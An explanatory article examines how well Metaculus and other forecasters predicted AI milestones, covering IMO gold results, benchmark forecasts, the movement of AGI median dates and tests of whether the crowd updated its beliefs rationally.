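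Open systems came later. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, reported that in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weights model that had achieved a gold-level score on that year's problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that took part officially in 2026 and scored 30, one point above the cutoff. The median forecast from October 2024 was about eight months too late if the DeepSeek result counts, and almost exactly right if the first result to count came at the 2026 contest. Both dates fall within the middle half of that forecast, so the question gives little support to the claim that Metaculus expected AI progress too late.

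The July 2025 result moved the forecast only slightly, towards a later date. By November the median was 28 August 2026, which makes sense for a yearly contest that no open system had won in 2025. The lower quartile is odder, because it was 15 July 2025, four months in the past. Some forecasters may have expected a backdated resolution, while others may not have returned to update. Metaculus automatically withdraws stale forecasts, but only after a tenth of the question's lifetime, which is nearly eight years here because the question runs until 2100.

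Metaculus forecasters expected progress too soon on a related question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) In December 2024 their median forecast was November 2025, but by that month the question was still open and the median had moved to July 2026. OpenAI had a model capable of gold by July 2025 but said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Only 15 people had forecast on this question in December 2024, so it is weak evidence about Metaculus forecasters as a whole.

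The crowd expected AI progress in programming to come later than it did. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, the user qumeric (2022) asked about the equivalent contest in informatics. The question resolved on 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the median forecast of 28 November. But Dillon's warning about date questions that resolve early applies here. A fair count would include every AI date question of the same age, including those whose event hasn't happened yet.

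Luck also played a part in the mathematics result. The two winning systems scored exactly the minimum for gold, so losing one point would have left each with silver. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. A harder fifth problem could have delayed the medal by a year, even with the same technology.

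### How other forecasters did

Several other groups have checked their AI forecasts more recently. Their figures show whether forecasters outside Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks, though none of the figures are Metaculus data.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions). The superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the progress that AI made on MATH, 7.2% to its progress on MMLU and 2.3% to an Olympiad gold by 2025. The experts did better, with 21.4%, 25% and 8.6%. Both groups expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their caution about AI didn't come from pessimism about technology in general.

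These errors don't extend to Metaculus. In August 2023, the Metaculus median for the following year's MATH and MMLU scores was above the medians of both groups. Metaculus forecasters gave about a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. They had an extra year of information, so their forecasts should have been closer, but by then they clearly expected faster benchmark progress than the two groups had.

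Forecasters who expected fast progress had smaller errors on benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
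| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Prieto had found the opposite pattern on Metaculus, where forecasts for benchmarks were too low and those for economic indicators slightly too high. The economic questions were mostly about share prices and the software industry's part in the US economy, which depend on many things besides AI. The revenue of AI companies more closely reflects how much people use AI, and in 2025 even enthusiasts underestimated it by almost half.

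The errors grew the following year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while AI experts came somewhat closer. Todd had forecast a best score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most other forecasters on the same panel, but the best score had already reached 94% by September. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd chose which forecasts to review, so this is less systematic than a count of every resolved question. The review also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by then.

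## The forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive

Metaculus's most quoted AI forecasts are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They have no score because the two questions behind them are still open. Their median dates have moved by decades since 2020, and one of those dates has already passed. These movements are some evidence, but they are easy to misread.

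### What would count as AGI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed in August. Both can run until the end of 2199. They cover only systems that somebody has tested and publicly announced.

A weakly general system must complete four tasks that a typical college-educated person finds easy. One is to pass a Turing test to the standard of the Loebner Prize, a defunct chatbot contest. In a Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Another task is to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to in a set of sentences. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the other two: solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring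 all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must do all four and be able to explain itself.

The general AI question is harder. According to the February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify it as a machine. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent, from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and solve programming problems in one attempt each.

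The exams and the programming are probably the smallest obstacles, since several models had scored above 86% on MMLU by 2024. Other conditions may go untested for a long time. The SAT task allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which outsiders can't check because AI companies rarely publish what they train on. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a chemical weapon reveals in a Turing test that it is an AI, however capable it is, so somebody would have to build a system that hides this. One good demonstration is enough for the harder Turing test and for the model car, but somebody has to want to stage it. When last checked, Metaculus had not accepted any system as meeting either list of conditions.

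### How the dates have moved

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the earliest figure for general AI, a 2020 median of about 2070. Language models drafted this RAND report, and its human authors checked and revised it. The table adds later figures, with the middle half of the forecast in brackets where available.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Recorded by |
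|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2050 | about 2070 | The Decoder; Sarma and colleagues |
| Around early 2022 | Oct 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 11 Oct 2022 | – | 2039 | Epoch AI |
| July 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| Around the start of 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 (Sep 2025 – May 2029) | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| 26 Feb 2026 | – | Apr 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 Mar 2026 | – | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
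| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – June 2041) | Metaculus |
| Between July and Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

The date in the second row is an inference. In July 2023, The Decoder described those medians as about a year old, but the general AI median was already 28 June 2036 in July 2022. The older figures fit the beginning of 2022 better.

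Most of the fall happened between then and the middle of 2023. A chart in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) showed the general AI median drifting later throughout 2021 and then dropping steeply. Commenters did not agree on a cause. The drop seemed to begin around December 2021, before the run of impressive new models the following spring, but the data were too noisy to identify the exact month.

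The general AI median did not fall steadily. Between July and September 2022 it went back up from 2036 to 2043, and by 11 October it was 2039. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so when n people have forecast, about √n new forecasts are enough to shift the aggregate substantially. That was about 18 people with the 314 forecasters of October 2022, and would be about 44 with today's 1,900. A swing of a few years can therefore reflect who happened to forecast that week.

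Leong's post also shows the danger of extrapolating from the chart. A straight line through all the data had the median falling by 5.5 years per calendar year, which implied that AGI would arrive on 9 October 2025. A commenter who used only the data from 2022 onwards got a fall of 16 years per year and AGI by Halloween 2023. The fall soon stopped. The latest median for general AI is only about a year earlier than it was in July 2023, after moving to 2033 in between, and the median for weakly general AI is 20 months later than it was in July 2023.

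### What it means that a median date has passed

In July 2023, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was January 2026. That month passed and the question stayed open. Metaculus can't score the forecast until the true date is known, or until 2200 if no system qualifies before then.

The miss is weak evidence that the crowd's forecast was too early. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's medians pass without the event about half the time. Suppose a more sceptical forecaster had given weakly general AI a 10% chance of arriving by January 2026. The sceptic gave the actual outcome a 90% chance and the crowd gave it 50%, so the outcome favours the sceptic by 1.8 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now think there is a 64%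 chance that the sceptic is right.

The median date in the March 2023 forecast, a little over two years away when Leong wrote, has also passed. This adds little evidence, since many of the same people were forecasting the same event four months earlier. It would tell us more if the question were still open in May 2029, the upper quartile of the forecast from around the start of 2025, because the crowd gave that only a 25% chance.

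Any error in these forecasts is in the opposite direction from the error in the benchmark forecasts, which were too low. Both errors can occur together because AI can improve faster than forecasters expect while nobody runs the particular Turing test that would settle the question.

### Whether predictable shifts show bad updating

When the medians dropped in the spring of 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that AGI could be catastrophic, complained that others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". If everyone could see where the forecast was heading, the crowd should have moved there at once. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, replied that Yudkowsky had published no forecast that anyone could score against the crowd's. Another critic mocked the prediction that the median would fall again by giving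 an 80% chance to a five-year fall within three years and an 85% chance to a five-year rise. Both happened within a year or so.

The complaint is based on a sound principle, but the principle applies to probabilities, not median dates. Someone who expects to believe tomorrow that AGI by 2035 is 60% likely should believe it today, so the probability of AGI by a fixed year should not, on average, drift in either direction.

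Take a forecaster who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each coming year. The median is 6.6 years away. If a year passes without AGI, which is 90% likely, the median is still 6.6 years away and the date has moved back by a year. Anyone could have predicted that. Yet the forecaster's probability of AGI within the original ten years behaves properly. It starts at 65.1%, and after the first year it will be either 100% or 61.3%:

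0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61.3% = 65.1%

News can also move a median in a predictable direction. Suppose forecasters give a 40% chance that current methods are enough and AGI arrives in 2030, and a 60% chance that they aren't and it arrives in 2060. The median is 2060. Once forecasters find out which is true, the median will either stay at 2060 or fall to 2030. A crowd that started with late dates could therefore have been updating correctly even if every large revision was towards an earlier date.

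A better check is how the probability of AGI by a fixed year has changed. Epoch AI recorded that in October 2022 the crowd gave a 29% chance of AGI by 2030. The latest distribution implies roughly 40 to 50%, depending on whether 2030 itself counts. A rise of that size is unremarkable, because a rational forecaster who starts at 29% can reach 50% up to 58% of the time (29 divided by 50). The earlier and larger fall in the median might look worse on this measure, but showing this would require the full distributions from early 2022.

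### The belief-movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the principle into a statistical test. The two economists measure how much a forecaster's probability p moves by adding up the squared changes, and measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster the two must match on average:

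expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Their example tracks the probability that two coin tosses both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. Each case is equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. The initial uncertainty is also 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75), and it always falls to zero by the end.

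Too much movement means the forecaster keeps changing their mind without learning anything. For a question that starts at 50%, simulations suggest a rational forecaster's total movement should exceed about 1.31 no more than 5% of the time. Exceeding that would take 33 swings of 20 percentage points. Too little movement suggests the forecaster underreacts to news, which is closer to Yudkowsky's complaint, but no single question can prove underreaction.

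The test also misses some steady drifts. A forecaster who climbs from 10% to 100% in nine equal steps is entirely predictable but still passes, because the movement (9 × 0.1² = 0.09) equals the initial uncertainty (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test detects a tendency to return to 50% and that other tests are better at catching drift towards one outcome. The test also doesn't work on the headline AGI dates. They prove that any path of changing expected values can be likely under some rational model, because expected values, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale from 0 to 1.

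They found that the forecasts of more than three thousand people on geopolitical questions moved about 20% more than they should have. Grilo ran the test on Metaculus in 2023, using the second half of each question's life. On 199 AI questions, the average movement was 0.022 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.014, so the crowd's forecasts seemed to move too much, if anything. But the result was far from statistically significant, with an average p-value of 0.41.

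That is weak evidence in the crowd's favour. Grilo tested the questions one at a time, and Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on data with a total movement below 3. Pooling all 199 questions would give a total movement of about 4.4, but some of them have numeric answers, and the formula for probabilities doesn't apply to those. A pooled test on the binary questions alone might settle whether the crowd overreacts to AI news, but it wouldn't settle whether the AGI median drifted predictably.

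### The case for relying on the dates

Metaculus uses the AGI question to showcase its work. *Less Noise, More Truth* calls the question a valuable resource, displays news articles that cite it, and then presents the site's record in elections and forecasting contests. That record comes from much shorter-range questions, though a reader could easily take it as support for the AGI dates.

Independent researchers have also given the forecast some weight. In a review of AI timelines, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each of five sources was to be well calibrated on this problem.

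| Source | Weight | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of strong forecasters | 0.40 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, who built a model of AI timelines | 0.17 | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy | 0.12 | 2060 |
| A 2022 survey of AI researchers | 0.08 | 2059 |

Nearly two-thirds of the weight went to the two sources with general forecasting records, and Samotsvety had picked its members partly for their results on Metaculus. Epoch warned against reading the weights as exact and said it was unclear how accurate Metaculus users are on long-term AI questions. Because the weights are a small team's opinions, they show that informed people took Metaculus seriously but don't measure its accuracy.

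The strongest point in Metaculus's favour is that the alternatives have no better record. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers have no track record on AGI either, and that their answers depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Metaculus at least fixes its criteria, publishes every change and reacts within days. Superforecasters have excellent records on other subjects but, as Todd found, not on recent AI progress.

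In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail. The best human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Problems in mathematics in 2026. Some experts told Alexander there was no real anomaly. If there is one, good calibration overall is a poor reason to trust anyone's predicted date for AGI, including the crowd's.

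### The case against

The most common objection is that these forecasts look years ahead, while the scores Grilo collected offer almost no evidence about AI forecasts made that early. Skill on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues add that superforecasters and specialists in an earlier tournament still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

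Critics also doubt that the criteria capture what people mean by AGI. All the tasks are short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to do an office job that involves weeks of work. Conversely, a system that could do all office work but couldn't build the model car would not resolve the general AI question. Sarma and colleagues think that concrete criteria like these produce earlier dates than surveys that use broader definitions. Some forecasters may also ignore the fine print and answer with their own idea of AGI in mind, in which case the median would mix forecasts of different things. The usual reply is that vaguer forecasts are worse because nobody can check whether they were right.

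The answers to related questions don't fit together well either. In the latest reading, Metaculus had a median of 28 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, although a superintelligent system would presumably be general too. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because medians don't add up the way averages do, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, against 1,900 for general AI. The mismatch was far worse when the general AI median was 2038, 11 years after the weakly general one, while the crowd expected superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI.

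Forecasters also have little to gain from fixing such things. A question that might not resolve for years doesn't affect this year's leaderboard, and most users are volunteers with thousands of other questions to choose from. Metaculus automatically withdraws stale forecasts, but this hardly helps because it takes about 18 years on questions this long. A forecast from 2020 can still count, though with a low weight. Prediction markets have a similar problem, because traders don't want to tie up their money for a decade.

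Sarma and colleagues propose funding tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would resolve soon enough to be scored. One obvious candidate is when AI agents will be able to complete several-week software projects on their own. Good results on such questions wouldn't guarantee a good AGI forecast. Jotto999 conceded that forecasters who are well calibrated three years ahead might be hopeless at thirty, but argued that they would still have a better chance than those who weren't calibrated even at three. That argument has become stronger since 2020, because the medians have moved from thirty and fifty years away to about one and four, close to the range that a milestone tournament could test.
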